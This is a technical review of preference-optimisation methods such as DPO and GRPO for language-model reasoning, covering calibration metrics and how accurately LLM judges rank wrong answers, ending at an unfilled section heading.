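# Evaluating preference optimisation for reducing errors and improving calibration in language model reasoning

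## How preference optimisation works and how its effects are measured

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training. Each training example is a question with two answers, one marked better than the other, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better one. Developers first used such comparisons to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful, with people marking the answers. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to reasoning tasks such as mathematics problems, where the model writes out intermediate steps and a program can often check the final answer against a key. Helpfulness ratings are a poor measure of success on these tasks, which depends on whether the model gets more questions right, whether its remaining mistakes are smaller, and whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

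### Sampling, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A program draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so repeated runs on one question give different answers, some right and some wrong. Much of the data for preference training comes from these varied answers.

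Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to improve such a model. It raises the probability of a set of good answers, token by token, but nothing in it lowers the probability of bad ones. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred replies in a dialogue dataset and also tracked the probability of the rejected replies. Both probabilities rose together, and some rejected replies became more likely than the preferred ones, because the model had learned what replies in that dataset look like, whether good or bad.

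A preference pair contrasts two answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. The generator is the model that writes the answers, and the judge is the model or rule that decides which one is better. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-2-70B-Chat as the generator to write 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The researchers sorted the solutions by whether the final number matched the answer key, then made ten right-over-wrong pairs per problem, each with a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one. Because they checked only the final number, a chosen solution could have reached it through faulty steps.

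The generator never solves some of the hardest problems. For these, Pang and colleagues used the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. Where no solution exists, researchers can build wrong-over-wrong pairs, in which both answers are incorrect but the judge rates the chosen one closer to correct. Making that judgement is much harder than checking a number against an answer key.

### The DPO loss

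The older way to train on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss function can replace both stages. For a single pair, the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is

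$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser"). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model being trained, which has parameters $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model, usually taken at the end of SFT. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is above 1 if training has raised the answer's probability and below 1 if training has lowered it. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets the scale. Logarithms are natural. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average of this loss over all pairs.

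The formula follows from the objective that RLHF already used. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for an answer. RLHF looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and without a penalty the language model can drift away from them or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible model under this objective has an exact form:

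$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, an extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's probability by about 2.7 before rescaling. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference model.

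This solution is no use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the question, it cancels in the subtraction. The DPO loss follows from replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training and finding the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable.

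The DPO loss depends on how the chosen answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall even when both probabilities fall. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, the model and the reference start out identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the expression in brackets becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5) = 0.139$, and the loss falls to 0.626. If the chosen answer's probability instead falls to 0.5 of its old value and the rejected one's to 0.125, the expression is $0.1 \times (\log 0.5 - \log 0.125) = 0.139$. The loss is again 0.626, because in both cases the chosen answer's probability has grown fourfold relative to the rejected one's. In the second case, however, the model has become half as likely to write the correct answer,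 and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which do not appear in this loss term.

When Pang and colleagues trained with plain DPO on their GSM8K pairs, the probability of the chosen solutions fell during training while the gap between them and the rejected ones widened. Accuracy after one round was 61.8%, against 55.6% for the untrained model. When they added an SFT term that directly raises the chosen solution's probability, that probability rose, and accuracy reached 73.1% on the same pairs. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that after DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. DPO trains the model to increase the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model, so a chosen answer that starts out much less probable can remain less probable even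 after a large relative increase.

The size of $\beta$ also affects confidence. To bring the loss on one pair down to 0.1 with $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to grow about six-billion-fold. The change per token can still be small. If a worked solution runs to 200 tokens, changing the probability of each token in one of the two answers by about 12% is enough. The loss never reaches zero, and increasing the ratio further always reduces it a little more.

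### Four variants, and GRPO

Several other methods alter one part of this recipe:

- IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaces the logistic curve with a squared error, so that training aims at a fixed gap between the two log-ratios.
- SimPO drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and demands that the chosen one lead by a set margin.
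- ORPO also drops the reference model, and adds to the ordinary SFT loss a term that raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.
- SPPO, from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, gives each answer its own target, so that the winner's log-ratio should rise by a set amount and the loser's should fall.

In the worked example, using the notation of Wu and colleagues with $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO loss is 0.742 whether the chosen answer's probability doubles or both answers' probabilities fall. DPO's loss is also the same in both cases. The SPPO loss is 0.371 in the first case and 0.409 in the second. ORPO's loss also differs between the cases because of its SFT term. SimPO's loss does not differ if the two answers are equally long.

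IPO addresses a different weakness, which is that DPO has no natural stopping point when the answer key always marks the correct answer as better. Such a key corresponds to a preference probability of 1, which the logistic function reaches only at an infinite gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO's squared error keeps the log-ratios near the reference model's, which minimising the DPO loss does not ensure. SimPO's margin is not a strict stopping point either. According to the derivation in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the push on the chosen answer stays strong after that answer has become the more likely of the two. The push still has half its maximum strength at the margin, and beyond it fades without vanishing.

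Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes from reinforcement learning, and it uses no stored pairs. As introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), it samples a group of $G$ answers to one question from the model itself and gives each a reward $R_i$. In the simplest case the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then receives an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

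Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with limits on the size of each update. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so an answer counts more when its outcome is rarer. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing.

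GRPO, like DPO, contrasts right answers with wrong ones. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) showed this exactly for a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation or the penalty for leaving the reference model. They rewrote the update as a sum over all pairs of answers in the group, with each pair weighted by the difference in reward. Pairs of two right or two wrong answers have no difference in reward and drop out, so a group with two right and six wrong answers gives twelve pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. Unlike DPO, GRPO uses pairs sampled from the current model throughout training. DPO also gives a pair less weight as the gap in probability between its answers widens, while GRPO's weights do not depend on that gap.

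### Three outcomes

Researchers who say that preference training "improved reasoning" may mean that a larger share of the model's answers are correct, that its remaining wrong answers are closer to the truth, or that it is better calibrated. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Error size, accuracy and calibration can change independently. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 100, and a model answers 160 before training and 104 afterwards, with 90% confidence each time. The error has shrunk from 60 to 4, but the share of correct answers has not changed, because 104 is still wrong, and the model is as overconfident as before. The smaller error may help someone who needs an estimate, but it would not help in an exam that gives marks only for the exact number.

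The average closeness of wrong answers can also fall when no answer has become worse. For example, if four wrong answers have closeness scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, where higher is better, their average is 0.55. If training corrects the two closest answers and leaves the others unchanged, the average for the remaining wrong answers drops to 0.25. This happens because the set of wrong answers has changed, so a fair comparison has to follow the same questions before and after training.

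### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers can measure accuracy by comparing a model's answers with an answer key, but to measure calibration they also need a number that represents the model's confidence. They have used at least five such measures.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. It needs no extra computation, but it shrinks as the answer gets longer. A 100-token solution in which each token has a probability of 99% has an overall probability of about 37%. The probability is also divided among different wordings of the same solution. Averaging the log-probability per token removes most of the length effect. Wang and colleagues use perplexity, a version of that average in which lower values mean more confidence. Both measures can be used to rank answers, but neither gives the probability that an answer is correct.

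The answer-token probability covers only the final answer, such as the letter in a multiple-choice question. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide it by the total probability of all permitted labels. If the letter B has a probability of 0.45, the other letters share 0.15, and the rest goes to words that are not valid answers, the confidence in B is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. This confidence tends to be high after a long chain of reasoning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that the model has usually settled on an answer before the final line, so the last tokens mostly repeat it.

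For open-ended answers, Xie and colleagues show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". More directly, the model can state its confidence as a percentage after its answer, though Wang and colleagues note that the result is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Confidence can also be measured from the model's behaviour, by sampling several solutions and checking how often they agree. If 14 of 20 sampled solutions end in the same number, the confidence in that number is 70%, but this takes twenty times the computation of a single answer.

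Training can affect these confidence signals differently. DPO on worked solutions directly changes the probabilities of those solutions. It affects a yes/no self-check or a stated percentage only indirectly, through the parameters that all the model's outputs share. A claim that training improved or damaged calibration is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which signal the researchers measured.

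### Expected calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Three scores each combine a model's confidence in its answers and whether those answers were right into a single number. A made-up set of ten answers, six of them right, is enough to compute all three.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
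| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and share right in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.11. Lower is better. The result depends on the grouping. With all ten answers in one group, the average confidence is 0.67, the share right is 0.60, and the ECE drops to 0.07, because the underconfidence in the middle row now offsets some of the overconfidence in the other two. Xie and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers.

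The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - a_i)^2$$

The four right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the wrong one adds 0.36. The two wrong answers at 0.2 add 0.04 each. The total is 1.61, which gives a Brier score of 0.161 when averaged over the ten answers. Lower is again better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so stating the actual probability of being right gives the best expected score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.30. Damani and colleagues use this property to build a training reward for stated confidence.

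AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how answers rank by confidence, not on the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Four of the right answers have confidence 0.9, and each ties with one wrong answer and ranks above three, scoring 3.5. The other two have confidence 0.6, and each ranks below one wrong answer, ties with one and ranks above two, scoring 2.5. The total is 19, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

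Halving every confidence in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.79, because the order does not change, but raises the ECE from 0.11 to about 0.31. It is just as easy to construct a model with a perfect ECE whose confidence does not help in deciding which answers to trust. In the standard example, from Wang and colleagues, a model reports 50% confidence in every answer and is right half the time. Its ECE is 0 because all its answers fall into one group, where confidence equals accuracy, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of answers is tied. Its Brier score is 0.25, worse than the invented set's 0.161, even though the invented set has a much higher ECE.

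Real models can also have similar AUROCs but very different ECEs. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.820 for Google's Gemma-3 12B and 0.833 for GLM-4 9B. The ECE was 0.200 for Gemma and 0.025 for GLM.

Changes in accuracy can also affect these scores. If a model gives 95% confidence to every answer and training raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15. Its confidence still doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so its AUROC stays at 0.5.

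### Calibration before and after human feedback

Concerns about how preference training affects calibration predate DPO. In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Their models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated by comparison, though a single temperature adjustment, which flattens all the probabilities, corrected much of the miscalibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report described the same pattern in a much stronger model in 2023. GPT-4's confidence on a set of exam questions tracked its accuracy closely before human-feedback training, but clearly less well afterwards.

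Xie and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to differences between training objectives. Pretraining and SFT train a model to match the distribution of its training data, so if 70% of the examples of some kind continue with answer A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Probabilities learned this way can serve as confidence, provided that the data resemble the questions the model will later face. Reinforcement learning instead moves probability towards whatever earns more reward, and a slight but steady advantage can push an answer close to certainty. DPO fits the probability that one answer beats another, and many different settings of the answers' own probabilities fit the same comparisons equally well. The loss alone therefore does not determine how confident the model becomes in any one answer, but experiments have shown that DPO tends to raise overconfidence.

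## Ranking wrong answers: how the judge, the filter and the generator change the training pairs

DPO treats every preference label as correct, so when a judge misranks two wrong answers, the pair trains the model towards the worse one. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) first measured how often language models pick the less wrong answer, then trained on wrong-over-wrong pairs.

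The researchers generated answers with Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered every question ten times. For each question, the researchers discarded the correct answers and formed every possible pair from each model's wrong ones. The three models then each judged the pairs from all three, including their own. Every question had a known answer, so the researchers could check each verdict against a closeness score.

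### Four tasks and their closeness scores

In Knowledge Crosswords, a question has three blanks, which the model must fill with people or works that fit a list of facts, such as who directed a film and who acted in it. The four options fill zero, one, two or three blanks correctly. The closeness score is the number of correct blanks divided by three, so a wrong answer scores 0, 1/3 or 2/3.

NLGraph is a set of problems about networks, and the main experiments used its shortest-path questions. The model sees a list of links, each with a weight, and has to find the route between two nodes with the lowest total weight. The closeness score is

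$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{|w_a - w_{\text{best}}|}{w_{\text{worst}} - w_{\text{best}}}$$

where $w_a$ is the weight of the route in the answer, $w_{\text{best}}$ the weight of the shortest route and $w_{\text{worst}}$ the weight of the longest route that visits no node twice. One graph in the paper has six nodes, numbered 0 to 5, and the model needs a route from node 0 to node 4. The shortest is 0→3→4, with a weight of 4, and the longest is 0→5→3→2→1→4, with a weight of 15. An answer of 0→2→3→4 weighs 6 and scores 1 − 2/11, or 0.82. An answer of 0→3→2→4 weighs 5 and scores 0.91, so a good judge should choose it over the other. The score ignores the reasoning, and a careful attempt with one slip scores the same as a lucky guess of equal weight.

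The third task is to write a short biography of a named person. Its closeness score is FActScore, an automatic measure that splits a text into single facts and computes the share supported by Wikipedia passages. Since almost no biography is free of errors, the researchers counted a biography as correct if it scored above 0.9 when they measured accuracy.

COM2 is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Its closeness score here comes from another model, Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is. In one question, Noah buys Everly a gift and later picks her up at the airport, and the task is to choose what Everly wants to do after both events. Vera ranks "says thank you" first, then "is shocked", "go out to eat" and "rest". People could reasonably disagree about the order of the last three, so when a judge ranks two wrong options differently from Vera, Vera's ranking may be the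 mistaken one.

### Five ways to choose the less wrong answer

The crudest method picks the longer answer, on the theory that more working brings an answer closer to a solution. It needs no judge. Repetition also needs no judge, and counts how many of the ten sampled answers agree. If three samples give a route of weight 8 and two give a route of weight 11, it picks the route of weight 8. Repetition does not work for biographies, because no two sampled biographies are the same.

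A third method uses the judge's token probabilities to calculate the probability of each answer's full text, and ranks the more probable answer higher. Longer texts tend to be less probable, so this method often ranks answers in the opposite order to the length rule. The researchers could obtain these probabilities from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o only for answers that those models had generated.

For pairwise comparison, the judge reads the question and both answers, reasons in under 100 words, and picks output 1 or output 2 as the better answer. Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt (position bias). To counter this, the researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and kept the pair only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

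The judge sees five answers to one question in a single prompt, comments briefly on each, and scores its correctness as a whole number from 0 to 5. In each pair, the answer with the higher score is preferred, and equal scores mean no preference. Yao and colleagues then applied a margin filter, keeping only the half or the tenth of pairs with the widest score gaps, so a pair scored 5 and 1 would survive and a pair scored 3 and 2 might not. They filtered by gaps in length, repetition and token probability in the same way.

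### Accuracy by judge and generator

GPT-4o was the best judge, and scoring with only the widest-margin 10% of pairs was its best method. Its verdicts then agreed with the closeness scores 70.9% of the time, an accuracy of 0.709. With the same method and filter, GPT-3.5 reached 0.590 and Llama-3-8B 0.558. The overall figures combine very different results:

| Judge | Answers from | Crosswords | Biographies | COM2 | Shortest path |
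| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.534 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 0.835 | 0.655 | 0.711 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.586 | 0.520 | 0.578 |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | 0.585 | 0.632 | 0.517 | 0.555 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.583 | 0.550 | 0.718 | 0.575 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 0.200 | 0.546 | 0.662 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | 0.654 | 0.551 | 0.458 | 0.579 |
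| Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 | 0.701 | 0.485 | 0.659 | 0.524 |
| Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | 0.800 | 0.632 | 0.662 | 0.500 |

The unweighted average of GPT-4o's twelve cells is 0.645. The published average of 0.709 is higher because it weights each cell by its number of pairs, and a generator that makes more mistakes produces far more pairs. Ten wrong answers to a question make 45 pairs, while four make six. GPT-4o scored 0.795 on Llama-3-8B's biographies and 0.534 on its COM2 answers. The biographies count for much more because, before any training, Llama-3-8B was right on 2.7% of them, compared with 66.9% of COM2 questions.

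Averaged over the three judges, scoring with the 10% filter reached 0.619, pairwise comparison with the order check 0.564, and token probability with the 10% filter 0.554. Repetition, which needs no judge, reached 0.566, though on only three tasks. Picking the longer answer did worse than chance, at 0.474. (The paper's text swaps the figures for token probability and repetition; those given here follow its results table.) A small model's verdicts were therefore no more accurate than a count of repeated answers. Skill at a task also correlated only weakly with skill at judging it (0.28 across all tasks).

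The main accuracies are the same in the conference version of the paper as in the first version, which Yao, Ding and colleagues posted in October 2024. The conference version adds rows for an "aggregated evaluator", but these are averages of six judges' accuracies, so they do not show how accurate a panel of judges would be if it voted.

### Judging one's own answers

GPT-4o averaged 0.69 over the four tasks when judging Llama-3-8B's answers, 0.72 on GPT-3.5's and only 0.52 on its own. Yao and colleagues conclude that models may be poor judges of their own work, and link this to earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves.

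The lowest figure, 0.400 on crosswords, is weak evidence. GPT-4o got most crosswords right, so there were few wrong answers to compare. The accuracies published for this cell with all pairs included are nearly all multiples of 1/106, which suggests about 106 pairs in total and about ten in the widest tenth. GPT-4o would then have ranked four of those ten correctly, and random guessing would do that badly or worse 38% of the time. The 0.200 for GPT-3.5 and the 0.800 for Llama-3-8B on the same answers are equally weak evidence.

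On the other three tasks, GPT-4o can be compared with five other judges of the same answers, including Mistral-7B and Google's Gemini-1.5 Flash and Pro, which Yao and colleagues also tested. On GPT-4o's biographies, the five scored between 0.546 and 0.632, and GPT-4o's 0.586 falls in the middle. On its shortest paths, they scored between 0.500 and 0.576, and GPT-4o scored 0.578. Both sets of answers were hard for every judge to rank. GPT-4o was clearly worse than the others only on COM2, where it scored 0.520 and each of them scored at least 0.662. A model that picks a wrong option because it rates that option as plausible may well rate it as plausible again when it acts as judge, but the experiment did not test this explanation. GPT-3.5 showed no such weakness, and its average score was higher on its own answers than on any other model's.

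The source of the answers also affects how consistent a judge's verdicts are. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges six answers to each question, written either by six models of differing ability or all by one model. Inconsistent verdicts were about three times as common when the answers were closer in quality, as they tend to be when one model writes them all. All the pairs in Yao and colleagues' experiments were of this harder kind. Pairs that mix a larger and a smaller model's answers are easier to label, and some researchers label them by model size alone.

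### How the filters raise accuracy

GPT-4o's accuracy depends heavily on which pairs count:

| GPT-4o's method | Share of pairs kept | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring, all pairs | 100% | 0.393 |
| Scoring, widest half | 50% | 0.641 |
| Scoring, widest tenth | 10% | 0.709 |
| Pairwise comparison, one order | 100% | 0.562 |
| Pairwise comparison, same verdict in both orders | 59.8% | 0.624 |

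Comparing GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.393 with a coin toss is misleading, because Yao and colleagues counted it as an error when GPT-4o gave two answers the same score although one was closer to correct. If a judge ties on a share $t$ of the pairs and is right on a share $a$ of the rest, its reported accuracy is $(1-t) \times a$. Chance level is therefore 0.5 only for a judge that never ties. A judge that gave every answer a random score from 0 to 5 would tie on a sixth of pairs and be right on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 0.417, while one that gave every answer a 3 would always tie and have an accuracy of zero.

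The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o tied. Accuracy was 0.641 on the half of the pairs with the widest gaps, which contributes 0.32 of the overall 0.393. The other half adds only 0.07, so GPT-4o ranked about 15% of those pairs correctly. Guessing would have ranked half of them correctly, so most must have been ties. If GPT-4o was right on half of the pairs it did separate in that group, ties made up about 35% of all pairs. Counting each tie as half right would raise the overall accuracy to about 0.57, close to the 0.562 for pairwise comparison in one order.

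Much of scoring's advantage over pairwise comparison also disappears when the filters keep similar shares of the pairs. Scoring reached an accuracy of 0.641 when its filter kept half the pairs, and pairwise comparison reached 0.624 when its filter kept about 60%. Scoring's lead grows to 0.085 only when the margin filter discards 90% of the pairs and keeps those with the widest score margins. Discarding that many is practical if wrong answers are easy to produce. The later training runs used 4,000 pairs each, so a set filtered this strictly would require 40,000 judged pairs. At an accuracy of 0.709, about 1,160 of the 4,000 labels would still be wrong.

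A filter can raise accuracy even when the judge has no ability. Yao and colleagues tried seven versions of Gemma-7B, a small Google model, each fine-tuned on a different set of instructions. The version trained on LIMA, a small curated set, had an accuracy of 0.098 on all pairs, 0.197 on the half with the widest score gaps and 0.501 on the tenth with the widest. Accuracy rose because the filter removed ties, and the verdicts that remained were no better than guessing. GPT-4o's 0.709 is clearly better than guessing, but its improvement from 0.393 comes mostly from removing ties. The smaller rise from 0.641 to 0.709 is better evidence that a wide score gap means a more reliable verdict.

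Later work suggests that the scoring scale causes many of these ties. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three newer judges rated the same 15,406 answers in five formats. Two answers drawn at random from the pool got the same score 24% to 30% of the time on a 1-to-5 scale and 10% to 14% of the time on a 0-to-100 scale. The format explained 97% of the variation in tie rates, and the choice of judge explained less than 1%. The 0-to-100 scale reduced ties less than its 101 values would suggest because the judges gave mostly multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues also found that the treatment of ties can reverse a comparison of formats. With DeepSeek as the judge, a simple accept-or-reject verdict was the best of the five formats when measured by Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that partly discounts ties, but the worst when measured by tau-a, which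 doesn't discount them.

When a judge gives two answers the same score on a coarse scale, its probabilities for the other scores can still show which answer it rates higher. For example, it may give both answers a 7 but assign an 8 a probability of 40% for one and 5% for the other. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) averaged the scores on a 1-to-9 scale, weighted by their probabilities. Using only the most probable score, GPT-4o tied on 17% of pairs in RewardBench, a test of agreement with human preferences, and Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35%. The averages picked the right answer in 72% and 69% of those tied pairs, respectively. The judges gave these scores without reasoning first. When they reasoned first, as the judges of Yao and colleagues did, their probabilities were concentrated around one score and averaging helped less. Wang,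 Zhang and Choi also gave half credit for ties, so their accuracies are not comparable with the 0.393.

### Position bias and the order check

The order check removed another kind of unreliable verdict, those that changed when the two answers were swapped. GPT-4o chose the same answer in both orders for 59.8% of pairs, Llama-3-8B for 28.6% and GPT-3.5 for 12.8%. Choosing at random would give the same answer twice in half the pairs. GPT-4o was only about ten points above that rate, and the two weaker judges were far below it, which suggests that they strongly favoured one position in the prompt.

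If a judge changes its choice when the two answers are swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on such pairs averages 0.5. Removing them raises average accuracy if the judge does better than chance. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.624 on the 59.8% of pairs it judged consistently. If it was 0.5 on the rest, its accuracy in a single order should be about 0.57, which is close to the observed 0.562. The check doesn't catch errors that a judge repeats in both orders, and more than a third of the verdicts that passed it were wrong.

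Newer judges are more consistent, but they still show position bias. Feng and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, similar to what Yao and colleagues had found, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3%. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were still inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges that had to pick a winner. Changing the order of the summaries flipped 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

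Flips are most common between answers of similar quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked judges which of two school texts was easier to understand and compared the results with teachers' ratings. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the ratings and on 66% of the closest. Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm when the aim is to rank many texts, because errors average out over many comparisons. This argument is weaker for preference training, where each verdict becomes a separate label. The order check is useful there, though it leaves fewer close pairs in the training set.

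The surviving verdicts are more reliable on some tasks than on others. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared a relevant passage with a less relevant one. Between 24% and 45% of pairs were ties because the verdict changed with the order, but the consistent verdicts were seldom wrong. When GPT-4o compared two wrong answers, its consistent verdicts were right only 62% of the time, so consistency is a much weaker sign of correctness for wrong-over-wrong pairs.

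### Batch size, distance and harder tasks

Yao and colleagues tried having GPT-4o score one, two, five or ten of Llama-3-8B's answers per prompt on two tasks, and chose five. With the 10% filter, five gave the best average accuracy, 0.723, compared with 0.710 for scoring answers singly. Moving from one answer to five raised accuracy on crosswords from 0.719 to 0.793 but lowered it on shortest paths from 0.701 to 0.652. This may be because a judge can compare crossword options side by side, whereas adding up the weights of a route requires no comparison.

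The distance between two answers had a larger effect. On the crosswords, the researchers grouped pairs by how many more blanks one answer had filled correctly than the other. Average accuracy was 0.696 for a gap of three blanks, 0.636 for two and 0.518 for one. These averages include pairs with a fully correct answer, and a gap of three is possible only in such a pair. Among wrong answers alone, accuracy was 0.607 for a gap of two and 0.51 for a gap of one. All these figures count ties as errors, which lowers them. Accuracy also varied among pairs with the same gap. With the 10% filter, GPT-4o was right on 87% of pairs with two correct blanks against one, but on only 53% of pairs with one against none, which is close to guessing.

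The judges lost most of their skill on harder problems. Yao and colleagues added NLGraph questions on maximum flow (how much a network can carry) and on matching applicants to jobs, along with beginner-level chess puzzles. The models often proposed illegal chess moves, so the researchers had them choose among four good moves from the chess program Stockfish and used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning as the closeness score. GPT-4o's accuracy with scoring and the 10% filter fell from 0.709 to 0.541. Pairwise comparison with the order check was slightly more accurate, at 0.568. Averaged over the three judges, accuracy was 0.585 for pairwise comparison and 0.550 for scoring, and Yao and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparison may suit difficult tasks better.

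Most of that lead comes from GPT-3.5, whose accuracy in pairwise comparison was 0.642. Without GPT-3.5, the averages are 0.557 and 0.549. GPT-3.5 also gave a consistent verdict on only 12.8% of pairs in the main experiments, and its accuracy after the order check varied widely. On Llama-3-8B's answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 0.802 for the full set of graph problems but 0.231 for the shortest-path questions in that set.

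## Training on wrong answers only: what improved, and what the averages conceal

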